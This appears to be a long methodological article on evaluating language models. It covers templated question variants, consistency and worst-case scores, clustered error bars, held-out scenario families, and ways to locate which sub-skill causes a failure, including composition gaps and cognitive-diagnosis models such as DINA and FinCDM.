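These results show that bad variants exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary work. Variants of medium difficulty typically led to small arithmetic errors, so some may have contained awkward numbers. Evaluators should read the hardest variants and treat any such feature they share as a structural parameter.

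### Average, consistency and worst case

A test with several variants of each template allows three measures of success:

- Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Consistency is the share of templates that the model solves on every variant.
- Worst-case accuracy is the average score on the hardest variant of each template.

Consistency and worst-case accuracy are equal if a model answers each variant only once and the hardest variant comes from the same set. A template then scores 1 on both if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. The measures can differ when the model answers each variant several times, or when a search finds harder variants outside the set.

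The table shows three invented models that answer 10 variants of each of 10 templates, with 10 attempts at each variant. Consistency here means solving every variant of a template in a single round of attempts.

| Model | Errors | Average | Consistency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails every variant of one template | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | Always fails one variant of each template | 90% | 0% | 0% |
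| C | Fails one in ten attempts at every variant | 90% | about 35% | 90% |

Model A may lack one rule, and supplying it could fix the problem. Model B has trouble with particular values, such as dates that run into the next year. Model C makes random errors, and even a small error rate compounds over ten variants, so its consistency is only about 35%. Asking it several times and taking the most common answer should help.

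Consistency depends heavily on the number of variants, so evaluators should report how many they used. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each variant will solve all of them 74% of the time with 15 variants but only 36% of the time with 50. When reporting worst-case scores, evaluators should also retest the lowest-scoring variant with fresh attempts, because its low score may be due to chance.

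*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) uses an early version of the consistency measure, counting a problem as solved only if the model answers the original and every generated version correctly. It calls the percentage fall from ordinary accuracy to this score the "reasoning gap", although arithmetic slips would produce the same gap without any failure of reasoning.

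A model can get similar average scores on two versions of a test and still answer many of the paired questions inconsistently. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,800 pairs of equivalent questions about the order of items in a chain. The model scored 70% on the originals and 72% on the equivalents, but it got both right in only 54.6% of pairs. If its successes on the two versions had been independent, that figure would have been about 50%.

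Current frontier models are more consistent but not perfect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts. With four attempts at each question in a family, their estimated chance of getting all 16 answers right averaged only 85.8%.

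Each model attempted each question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that four attempts drawn at random would all be correct. This measure is strict. If five of the six are correct, the chance is only one in three, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong attempt.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the results probably exaggerate how unreliable models are on simple tasks in general. Most of the errors (73%) were in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The exam therefore can't show how consistently these models would calculate interest from a typed invoice.

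### Why variants aren't independent evidence

Fifty variants of one template provide much less information than 50 unrelated questions. The variants share a method and most of their wording, so a model that misunderstands the interest clause will probably fail all of them. The usual margin of error is too narrow here because its calculation assumes that the answers are independent.

The size of the problem depends on the within-template correlation, ρ. A value of 0 means that results on variants of the same template are no more alike than results on different templates. A value of 1 means that the model solves either all of a template's variants or none. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula from survey research for the design effect, the factor by which the correlation reduces the information in a sample. For m variants per template, it is:

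design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

If a test has 20 templates with 50 variants each, and scores on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 49 = 15.7. The 1,000 items then provide as much information as about 64 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 15.7). At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error widens from about 2.5 percentage points to about 10.

The table shows other ways to build the test, with the same accuracy and correlation.

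| Templates | Variants of each | Total items | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 | 11.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 9.8 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 | 9.6 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 3.7 points |

When scores on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.3, going from 50 to 500 variants per template hardly improves precision. However many variants the program generates, 20 templates can never give more precision than about 67 independent items (20 ÷ 0.3). Spreading the same 1,000 items over 200 templates instead of 20 reduces the margin of error by more than half. An evaluator with limited time should therefore write more templates and generate only a few variants of each, unless the main question is consistency on a particular template.

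This also changes the earlier estimate that 200 items per skill would give a margin of about 5.5 points. At this correlation, 20 variants of each of 10 templates would give only as much information as about 30 independent items.

The wider margin applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks in general. If a company uses a model for only these 20 kinds of question, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty, and testing many variants of each will measure performance precisely.

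The evaluator doesn't know the correlation in advance. One solution is a clustered bootstrap. A program draws 20 templates at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants of each. It calculates the average score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates 2,000 times, and Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families. A formula called the clustered standard error also accounts for the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes it as a sliding scale between treating each group as a single observation and treating every question as independent.

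Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. With fewer, clustered formulas tend to underestimate the error, so a test with 20 templates may be even less precise than it appears. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that estimates a separate success rate for each group of questions.

Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a reported margin of 3 points should be 6.

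### Holding out scenario families

Evaluators and developers often adjust a system before its final test, for example by rewriting the prompt, adding worked examples or fine-tuning the model. The final test should use questions that played no part in those adjustments. The choice of held-out questions determines what the result shows.

| What the evaluator holds out | Example | What success shows |
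|---|---|---|
| Variants | Late invoices with new names, amounts and dates | The system can handle new values in a familiar template |
| Scenarios | Late rent, after adjustments based on invoices | The method carries over to a new setting |
| Whole scenario families | Every question about discounts for early payment, after adjustments based on late-payment interest | The skills carry over to a different method |

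Splitting the variants at random tests only whether a model can handle new versions of problems it has trained on. In the LPDS study, for example, Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on hard GSM-Symbolic variants, and its accuracy on the test set rose from 69% to 83%. Fine-tuning on easier variants raised it only to 73%. But the test set contained 10 variants of each of the 99 templates in the experiment, so the training questions must have come from the same templates. The gain shows that the model learned to handle new names and numbers, but not that it got better at solving new types of problem.

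To hold out whole families, the evaluator has to group the templates by solution method before generating any variants. Suppose a test of payment work has 12 families, including late-payment interest, early-payment discounts and part payments. The evaluator could use eight to adjust the prompt and keep four for the final test. Late rent and late invoices must stay on the same side of the split, because they use the same method even though the documents look different.

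Four families are too few for a precise estimate, however many variants each contains. The evaluator can make better use of the data by testing on each of the 12 families in turn. Each round starts from the original prompt, which the evaluator adjusts on the other 11 families before testing it on the one held out. This takes much more work, and an evaluator who remembers earlier results may let them influence later adjustments.

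Holding out a family doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model, because the model's original training data may have contained similar questions. Keeping whole families private reduces this risk, and Kelly and colleagues kept 108 of their 136 private.

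## Which part caused a failure on the whole task?

Sometimes a wrong answer is enough to identify the mistake. The invoice template calculates what each likely mistake would produce, so a model that answers 278.79 euros instead of 282.67 has probably divided by 365 instead of 360. Few professional tasks allow this, because a model can make mistakes that nobody listed, or several at once. For other tasks, an evaluator can label the errors in the model's written solution, check each step against a reference solution, or supply correct intermediate answers until the model succeeds.

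### Labelling errors in the written solution

Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench into knowledge errors (a wrong formula or rule), extraction errors (a wrong value from the patient note), computation errors and other errors. In a manual check of 200 cases, 89% of GPT-4's labels were right.

Counting only the earliest error in each answer avoids blaming a later step for an earlier mistake, since a model that recalls the wrong formula will probably look for the wrong values too. But it also hides weaknesses in the later steps.

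Suppose a model answers 100 invoice questions. It uses the wrong day-count convention in 40 of them, and it miscounts the days in one question out of five, whichever convention it uses. Under the earliest-error rule, 40 failures are classed as knowledge errors and 12 as counting errors. The other eight miscounts are left out because they occur in answers that already have a knowledge error. Supplying the convention would raise accuracy from 48% to 80%, rather than the 88% these totals suggest, because those eight miscounts would remain.

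The medical results show a similar pattern. The table shows how often each type of error came first, as a share of all Llama 3 70B's answers, before and after the researchers added a worked example that revealed the formula.

| Earliest error | Without the example | With the example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 43% | 20% |
| Extraction | 10% | 12% |
| Computation | 11% | 23% |
| Other | 0% | 5% |
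| All wrong answers | 64% | 60% |

Knowledge errors fell by 23 points, but wrong answers fell by only 4. A better measure of a later step is its error rate among answers that were right up to that point. Without the example, 47% of answers had the right formula and values, and about 23% of those contained a computation error. With it, the figures were 68% and about 34%. The computation error rate may have risen because the example helped the model get harder formulas right.

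The alternative is to record every error in an answer, as the audit of CreditCardQA did. This gives more information, but some later steps can't be judged. If a model recalls a formula that doesn't use the patient's weight, nobody can tell whether it would have found the weight in the note. Labelling several errors per answer is also difficult for an automatic judge. Wang, Xia and colleagues compared labels for six types of error in medical calculations. For every type, a language model agreed with experts less often than non-experts did.

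### Checking every step

Wang, Xia and colleagues also rescored the medical calculations step by step. A language model checked the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final result, and an answer counted as correct only if it passed all four checks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the original scoring to 43.6%.

One question asked for a patient's sodium level, corrected for high blood sugar. The measured sodium was 127 and the glucose 527, so the correct answer was 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43. It used the wrong coefficient and didn't subtract 100 from the glucose, but the original benchmark accepted its answer because it was within 5% of the correct one.

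The step checks may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also tightened the tolerance. They required an answer with two decimal places to be within 0.005 of the correct value, which would have caught the sodium error even without a formula check. It is unclear how strictly the judge applied this rule, since its published instructions allow answers rounded to the nearest whole number. The researchers could have separated the two effects by applying only the new tolerance to the same answers.

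The choice of judge can matter even more. The researchers measured how often their own system, calculating without Python, got the arithmetic right when its earlier steps were correct. The figure was 77% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, 87% with GPT-4o-mini and 96% with GPT-4.1. Arithmetic therefore looks like a serious weakness if DeepSeek-R1 is the judge, but a minor one if GPT-4.1 is.

Xie and colleagues avoid a judge by comparing a model's steps with FinChain's worked solution automatically. Their score, ChainEval, works as follows:

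step match = similarity of wording × (1 if the results agree within 5%, otherwise 0)

alignment = 1 − (total cost of the best pairing ÷ number of pairs)

ChainEval = 0.9 × alignment + 0.1 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

Dynamic time warping finds the best pairing of steps, keeping them in order but allowing for extra, missing or merged ones. Closer matches receive a lower penalty. The researchers chose the weights 0.9 and 0.1 because those values gave the closest agreement with experts' ratings.

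Suppose the reference solution for the 15 June invoice has three steps, with results of 106 days, 0.2944 of a year and 282.67 euros. Take the cost of a pair as 1 minus its match, and suppose the wording of each step has a similarity of 0.8 to the reference. A correct solution then scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. A model that divides by 365 gets 106 days, 0.2904 and 278.79 euros. All three results are within 5% of the reference, so it also scores 0.82. A model that starts from the issue date gets 136 days, 0.3778 and 362.67 euros. None of these match, so it scores 0, although it counted and multiplied correctly. ChainEval therefore misses the first model's wrong convention, and it can't show that the second model's only mistake was the start date.

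GPT-4.1 gave the correct final answer to 84.7% of FinChain's questions but scored 65.3 out of 100 on ChainEval. A correct solution also loses points for using different words, so this gap doesn't measure faulty reasoning. The score also depends on formatting, because a program finds the steps by looking for labels such as "Step 1". Xie and colleagues validated ChainEval on 100 responses in which experts' ratings of the reasoning and of the final answer had a correlation above 0.94. The sample therefore probably contained few correct answers with bad reasoning, which are the cases a step score should catch.

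Both labels and step checks are also limited because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached the answer. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem and uses a method that needs only the model's answers.

### Supplying correct intermediate answers

STaD, short for Scaffolded Task Design, makes a question easier one step at a time:

1. A strong "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits a question into sub-tasks and answers each one.
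2. The teacher rewrites the question with the first sub-task's answer filled in, then with the first two, and so on. It never fills in the last one, because that is the answer to the question.
3. The teacher solves every version. If it gets any of them wrong, the researchers discard the question, because one of the intermediate answers may be wrong.
4. The teacher groups similar sub-tasks into skills, such as converting units of time.
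5. The tested model answers the original question. If it fails, it tries the easier versions.

The minimum level of support, k, is the smallest number of supplied answers with which the model succeeds. A value of 0 means the model needed no help, and −1 means it failed every version.

In one school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Suppose a model can't work out how much she earns. It still fails when told that she uses seven eggs, but answers $18 when also told that nine are left, so k is 2. An and colleagues infer that the model can multiply but can't combine the subtraction with the multiplication.

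They applied the method to six small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Granite 3.3 and Llama 3 families, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before filtering | Questions kept | Average number of sub-tasks | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Time (dates and schedules) | 1,850 | 1,448 | 4.6 | 18–46% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 1,176 | 3.9 | 78–94% |
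| Math-Hard (competition problems) | 1,324 | 773 | 5.5 | 25–46% |

The filter barely changed the difficulty of the first two sets. On Math-Hard, however, Granite 8B scored about 10 points higher on the remaining questions than on the full set, so the filter probably removed harder ones.

Models with the same total score needed different amounts of help. Qwen 3B and Granite 8B both solved about 32% of the Test of Time questions. In 65 of these questions, the model must work out how many meetings would fit into the hours when two people are both free. Even when given every intermediate answer except the last, Qwen 3B failed 23% of this set, while Granite 8B failed only 8%. On 61 questions that mix unit conversion with adding or subtracting durations, Qwen 7B solved 67% alone and the rest with help. Llama 3B solved 10% alone and failed 59% even with help.

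To check that the supplied answers caused the successes, the researchers replaced them with placeholders such as "[VALUE]" in versions that three of the models had solved. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%, so the new wording alone explains few of the successes.

An and colleagues also report that models have some skills in isolation but fail to use them in context. For example, arithmetic on durations was not among the weakest skills in isolation, but models often needed help with it on whole questions. The evidence that models have these skills in isolation is weak, because they got only 42% to 71% of the separate duration sub-tasks right, and 23% to 35% of those on reading dates.

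The separate tests also seem to have been harder than the same steps within a question. On GSM8K, the models scored 11% to 29% on extracting numbers from text, although they solved at least 78% of the whole problems, which require that skill. Qwen 7B solved 67% of the unit conversion questions, although multiplying its separate scores for the steps predicts about 17%. The separate tests may have lacked context that the full question provides.

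Another weakness of supplying answers is that it shortens the task. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing each of four steps. It will solve 41% of the questions without help, but 64% when it receives the first two answers, even though those two steps are no harder for it than the others. Because STaD always adds answers in order, it also can't show whether the second answer would have been enough without the first. An evaluator can reduce both problems by supplying each answer separately and repeating every version several times.

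The result also depends on how the teacher divides the task. When An and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher instead, on average 3.7 of each model's five most common sticking points stayed the same.

### When the steps are right but the whole is wrong

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a model a mathematics problem on its own, then with a list of the steps, and finally with the list and the correct intermediate answers. They also ask it each intermediate step as a separate question. If the model answers all of these questions correctly but never solves the whole problem, they attribute the failure to combining the steps.

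They tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on 354 problems. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems fell into this category, or 24% to 37% excluding likely grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but when given the answers to both steps, it still failed the full problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

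These percentages don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because the researchers selected problems that one Qwen model had failed as a whole but solved in parts. The explanation is also uncertain, because a model passed a step if it succeeded in just one of eight attempts. A model with a 25% chance per attempt would pass 90% of the time. More importantly, the researchers didn't test the final step separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the problem. A model that fails when given the answers to all the other steps may simply be unable to do the final one.

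### Do the parts predict the whole?

Separate scores allow a prediction for the whole task. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of separate invoice items for extraction, 90% for the day-count convention, 97% for counting and 98% for calculation. If it needs all four to get the right answer, the product rule predicts:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.81, or 81%

The rule assumes the parts are independent, meaning success on one doesn't change the chance of success on another. But a long or badly written contract may cause several failures at once. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the model solves 90% of the tasks, its score on the weakest part. If they never overlap, it solves 100 − 5 − 10 − 3 − 2 = 80%. Dependence between the parts can therefore explain any score from 80% to 90%, but a score clearly below 80% needs another explanation.

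Each repetition of a step counts as a separate part. If a customer has twelve late invoices and the model has a 98% chance of calculating the interest correctly on each, its chance of getting all twelve right is only 0.98¹², or about 78%. An evaluator who counts the calculation as a single part would expect 98%.

The prediction has its own margin of error, since each part's score is an estimate. With n independent items for each part, the approximate 95% margin is:

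margin = 1.96 × product × √(sum over the parts of (1 − p) ÷ (p × n))

With 200 items per part, the prediction has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the model solves 71% of 200 whole tasks, it falls about 10 points short of the prediction. The margin of error for that difference is about 8 points, so the shortfall is probably real.

### The composition gap

The composition gap is how far success on a whole task falls below what success on its parts would predict. One common way to calculate it uses the product rule, which predicts success on the whole by multiplying the success rates on the parts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) applies this rule to pairs of school arithmetic problems, where the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. The other common way is to test the parts and the whole on the same cases, then compare how often the model gets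 every part right with how often it gets the whole right. Unlike the product rule, this method doesn't require the parts to be independent.

Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 as the "compositionality gap", using questions that link two facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a simple example with three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which correctly answered 19 or 20 of 20 questions about each single fact but only 11 to 14 of the linked questions. A model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might stop at "Denmark".

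Larger models now have little trouble with such questions, but they can still fail when the steps are of different kinds. In *AgentCoMa*, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 61 open models on questions that combine common sense with one arithmetic operation. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment. The answer is five. The median model scored above 85% on each step separately but 42% on the full questions. On Press and colleagues' two-fact questions, this gap was small or absent.

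The table shows three of the models and a group of people without special training, in percent.

| | Common sense alone | Arithmetic alone | Product of the two | Both right on the same case | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 84 | 68 | 68 | 33 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93 | 94 | 88 | 89 | 61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 96 | 90 | 90 | 73 |
| People | 84 | 89 | 75 | 79 | 83 |

For the models, the product of the two steps' accuracies is almost the same as the share of cases where both steps were right, so dependence between the steps doesn't explain the gap. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that such mixed questions are rare in training data and that models treat them as purely mathematical. The separate questions may also fail to test a skill that the whole question requires. The common-sense question asks which items belong in the cabinet, but in the whole question the model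 has to notice for itself that it must choose. People didn't need to be told to choose, and they did slightly better on the whole questions than on both parts.

The size of the gap depends on how the task is structured, and it can also depend on the number of steps. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), models first had to show that they reliably knew each fact in a chain. Failure rates for chains of the same length still differed by up to 66 percentage points depending on the task's structure. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, gave a system the full structure of the links between facts. The system's accuracy was 100% for chains of three or four links and 50% for chains of ten, although it didn't fall steadily in between.

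Some studies of combined skills can't measure the gap precisely. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rated 17 models on single abilities and on pairs such as coding with reasoning. Of 58 combined scores, 38 were below both single scores and the other 20 were closer to the weaker one. These scores are quality ratings rather than success rates, so the product rule doesn't apply. The combined tasks also used different questions, which may have been harder in other ways. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) asked models to write a few sentences that use several skills, such as a metaphor and a red herring in a text about sewing. Most models of the time struggled to combine three skills. To measure a gap, an evaluator would also need to know how often each model could use one of those skills alone.

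### Skills that fail to combine

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) tested combinations of skills under much tighter control. The researchers taught small models separate skills through soft prompts, which are blocks of learned numbers placed before the input that leave the model itself unchanged. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, so 66473782 becomes 66747328. Other skills edit a name or a total in a record.

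The researchers then asked the models to apply two skills in a fixed order, in either one call or two. With two calls, the model wrote out the first result and received it as the input for the second skill. Average accuracy across the models was 88% to 100% with two calls but at most 7.6% with one. For the digit skills, one-call accuracy was significantly lower than the product of the two separate success rates for all 27 pairs on all four models.

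Success also depended on the particular version of a skill. On two models, the researchers retrained skills alongside fixed partners, which raised median accuracy on the combinations to 98% and 95%. When they replaced each partner with another soft prompt that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, accuracy fell to 13% and 0.5%.

These results are weak evidence about professional work with current models. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, the skills were artificial, and the models didn't reason in writing. The two-call condition also allowed more computation. But the design is useful for other tests. For example, if a model calculates late-payment interest correctly only when it writes down the day count first, the evaluator can report that and recommend prompting for the day count first.

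### Locating the gap in the invoice task

An evaluator can use the product rule and supplied answers to find where a gap arises. The table continues the invented invoice example, in which the product rule predicts a success rate of 81% and the model's actual rate is 71%.

| Supplied with the question | Predicted from the separate parts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 71% |
| The amount, rate and dates | 86% | 86% |
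| The convention, explained | 90% | 79% |
| A calculator | 83% | 72% |

Each prediction leaves out the part that the help replaces. Explaining the convention raises the score more than providing a calculator does, but neither raises it to the predicted score. Supplying the amount, rate and dates does, so the failure comes from extracting those values.

Dividing the score without help by the score with help on one part gives a rough success rate for that part within the whole task. For extraction, this is 71 ÷ 86 = 83%, compared with 95% on the separate items. For the convention, it is 71 ÷ 79 = 90%, the same as on its separate items. The separate extraction items were probably too easy. They may have asked for the due date by name, while in the whole question the model must decide which date on the invoice it needs. Asking "From which date does interest run?" would test that choice directly.

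## Can skill profiles be estimated from questions that mix skills?

A skill profile is a model's estimated level on each skill. The most direct way to get one is to test each skill with its own questions, but most existing questions mix skills, and new ones take time to write. Educational testing has methods for inferring separate skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers on mixed questions.

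### The skill map and the DINA model

The usual starting point is a skill map with a row for each item and a column for each skill. A 1 means that the item requires that skill.

| Item | Question | Counting | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many days are there from 1 March 2026 up to but not including 15 June? | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | How many days does the euro money market count in a year? | 0 | 1 |
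| 3 | What fraction of a year is that period on the euro money market? (Don't simplify the fraction.) | 1 | 1 |

The answers are 106, 360 and 106/360.

DINA, which stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", is a simple statistical model for such a map. It assumes that a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it, and that an item requires all the skills in its row. Someone with all of them may still slip, and someone without them may guess correctly. For an item with slip rate s and guess rate g:

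P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

η is 1 if the test-taker has every skill the item requires and 0 otherwise. The chance of success is therefore 1 − s with all the skills and g if any are missing.

Suppose every item has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, and a language model answers only item 1 correctly. The table shows how likely this result is under each skill profile. The last column gives the probability of each profile, assuming all four were equally likely before the test.

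| Counting | Convention | Item 1 right | Item 2 wrong | Item 3 wrong | Product | Probability of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 79% |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 2% |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 18% |

The model can probably count (80%) and probably doesn't know the convention (97%). More items would make the diagnosis more certain. Each correct answer to a counting-only item multiplies the odds that the model can count by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so three correct answers alone would raise the probability from 50% to about 99%.

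DINA can be misleading when a model has both skills but can't combine them. If the model answers items 1 and 2 correctly and fails item 3, the same calculation gives only a 20% chance that it has both skills. DINA can explain these results only as a slip on item 3 or a lucky guess on item 1 or 2. If the evaluator estimates slip rates from many models' answers, a composition gap may appear as an unusually high slip rate on items that require both skills.

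### When two skills can't be told apart

Suppose all three items required both counting and the convention. A model that lacked counting, the convention or both would have the same 20% chance of success on every item. If it failed all three, DINA would give each of these three profiles a probability of 33%. A thousand more items of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the profiles, because DINA predicts the same results for all three.

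Counting-only items show whether a model can count, but a model that can't count will fail the combined items whether or not it knows the convention. The test therefore also needs items that require only the convention.

In 2019 Gu and Xu worked out the exact conditions for estimating a DINA model from answers alone. Every skill needs at least three items, including at least one that requires no other skill. After one single-skill item is set aside for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining items. The three-item example is too small to meet these conditions, but it worked because the slip and guess rates were already known.

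The map also has to be right. If item 2 requires a calculation that the map leaves out, a model that calculates badly will look as if it doesn't know the convention. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) argues that the work of making the map, rather than the statistics, keeps these methods from wide use, since experts have usually had to label every item by hand. Language models can help, but their accuracy varies. The paper describes a study of a 20-item reading test in which the best AI-written map had a kappa of 0.63 with a validated map, better than any of four human raters. The other AI models did worse than the human raters, and newer versions scored lower a year later.

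### FinCDM and accounting concepts

FinCDM (Kuang et al., August 2025) applies cognitive diagnosis, the family of methods that includes DINA, to language models in finance. A professor and two students wrote 210 questions in Chinese, three for each of 70 concepts such as leases, fixed assets and long-term investment decisions. They based the questions on China's exam for certified public accountants, then labelled each one with the concepts it requires.

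With 70 concepts, DINA would have to consider 2^70 possible profiles. Kuang and colleagues instead used matrix co-factorisation, which looks for a smaller set of hidden skills that can reproduce both the models' answers and the skill map:

answers ≈ E × U

skill map ≈ E × V

mastery = Uᵀ × V

E describes how much each question depends on each hidden skill, U how strong each model is in each hidden skill, and V how the hidden skills relate to the 70 concepts. None of the values in E, U and V can be negative. Because the method adds up the contributions of the hidden skills, strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which DINA doesn't allow.

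They tested 30 models, with ten responses to each question, and counted a concept as mastered if its score was above 0.9. Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (256k) | 84% | 34 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 33 of 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 39 of 70 |
| GLM-4 | 63% | 40 of 70 |
| GPT-4 | 63% | 25 of 70 |

Doubao and Gemini had the same accuracy but different strengths. Gemini did better on leases and contingencies, while Doubao did better on investment, financing and working capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got all six questions on two of the concepts wrong, which its average did not show. Five auditing experts labelled these six questions without seeing the original labels, and four of the experts chose the same two concepts for all six.

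Kuang and colleagues also applied the 70 concept labels to 101 accounting questions from FinEval, an older benchmark. The questions covered only 38 of the concepts, and commercial law came up 13 times. Gemini 1.5 had mastered as many of the 38 concepts as any other model, but its accuracy was only 66%, partly because it was weak on commercial law.

The mastery counts need caution because the mastery score may reflect more than a model's success on a concept's own questions. GLM-4 gave the equivalent of about 132 correct answers. If it had answered every question on 40 concepts correctly, that would account for 120 of them, leaving only 12 correct among the other 90 questions. Doubao gave the equivalent of only 34 wrong answers, yet it failed to master 36 concepts. The equations also don't make the score a true probability.

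Three questions is also a small sample for one concept. A model that could answer 70% of all possible questions on leases would have a 34% chance of getting all three right if they were chosen at random. The labels don't separate domain knowledge from general skills either. To do that, the map would need columns for extraction, counting and calculation as well as accounting concepts.

### The general-scales study

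The 18 scales that Zhou and colleagues use, in a study that *Nature* published in April 2026, replace the ones and zeros of a skill map with levels of demand. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, everyday knowledge |
| Thinking and language (11) | Locating information, comprehension, expression, abstraction, judging relevance, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
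| Other demands (2) | How unusual the item is, how long it takes |

A separate measure, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess.

Each step up a scale is meant to make people who can answer about ten times rarer. At level l, a random group of 10^l people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can answer. This means about one person in four should be able to answer at level 1, and about three in a thousand at level 3.

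The study covers 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated all of them, using written descriptions of each level with three examples. To check these ratings, the study's five human raters rated a sample of items and discussed their ratings until they reached a consensus. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the consensus averaged 0.86 across the scales, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94. GPT-4o therefore put items in roughly the same order as people did, but its ratings could still have a consistent bias, because a rater who placed every item one level too high would still have a perfect rank correlation.

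The ratings showed that many benchmarks measure more than their names suggest. For example, questions from a Chinese civil service exam are supposed to test logical reasoning, but they also require considerable ability on almost all the other scales.

### Reading an ability from a success curve

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot its accuracy at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve:

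P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the demand, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. If k were 1, it would correctly answer about 79% of items at demand level 3 and 33% at level 5.

A model's ability, unlike its accuracy, shouldn't depend on how many hard items the test contains. Llama's accuracy on the 3,785 items used for its curve was 62%. Repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. The estimate also uses only that model's answers, so adding newer models to the study doesn't change it.

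Zhou and colleagues separate knowledge from other demands by leaving out items where another demand is higher. For instance, the curve for natural-science knowledge at level 4 includes only items rated 4 for that knowledge and no higher than 4 on any other demand. In one of their examples, a question about a 58-year-old man requires level 5 knowledge of applied sciences, level 4 knowledge of natural sciences and level 2 quantitative reasoning, so it counts only towards the curve for applied sciences.

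This method reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it. An item rated 4 for both knowledge and quantitative reasoning counts towards both curves, and a failure lowers both ability estimates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in their collection. Testing every combination of levels would take more than 600 trillion items.

The curves are also fitted with an assumed point, where every model's accuracy falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20, and this point gets half the weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 are therefore partly extrapolation, especially since the collection has few good items at the highest level.

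The 15 models, all now old, ranged from Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models gained most in logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, judging relevance and understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested understanding other minds. A small model that learned reasoning from a larger one could therefore calculate well but lack domain knowledge.

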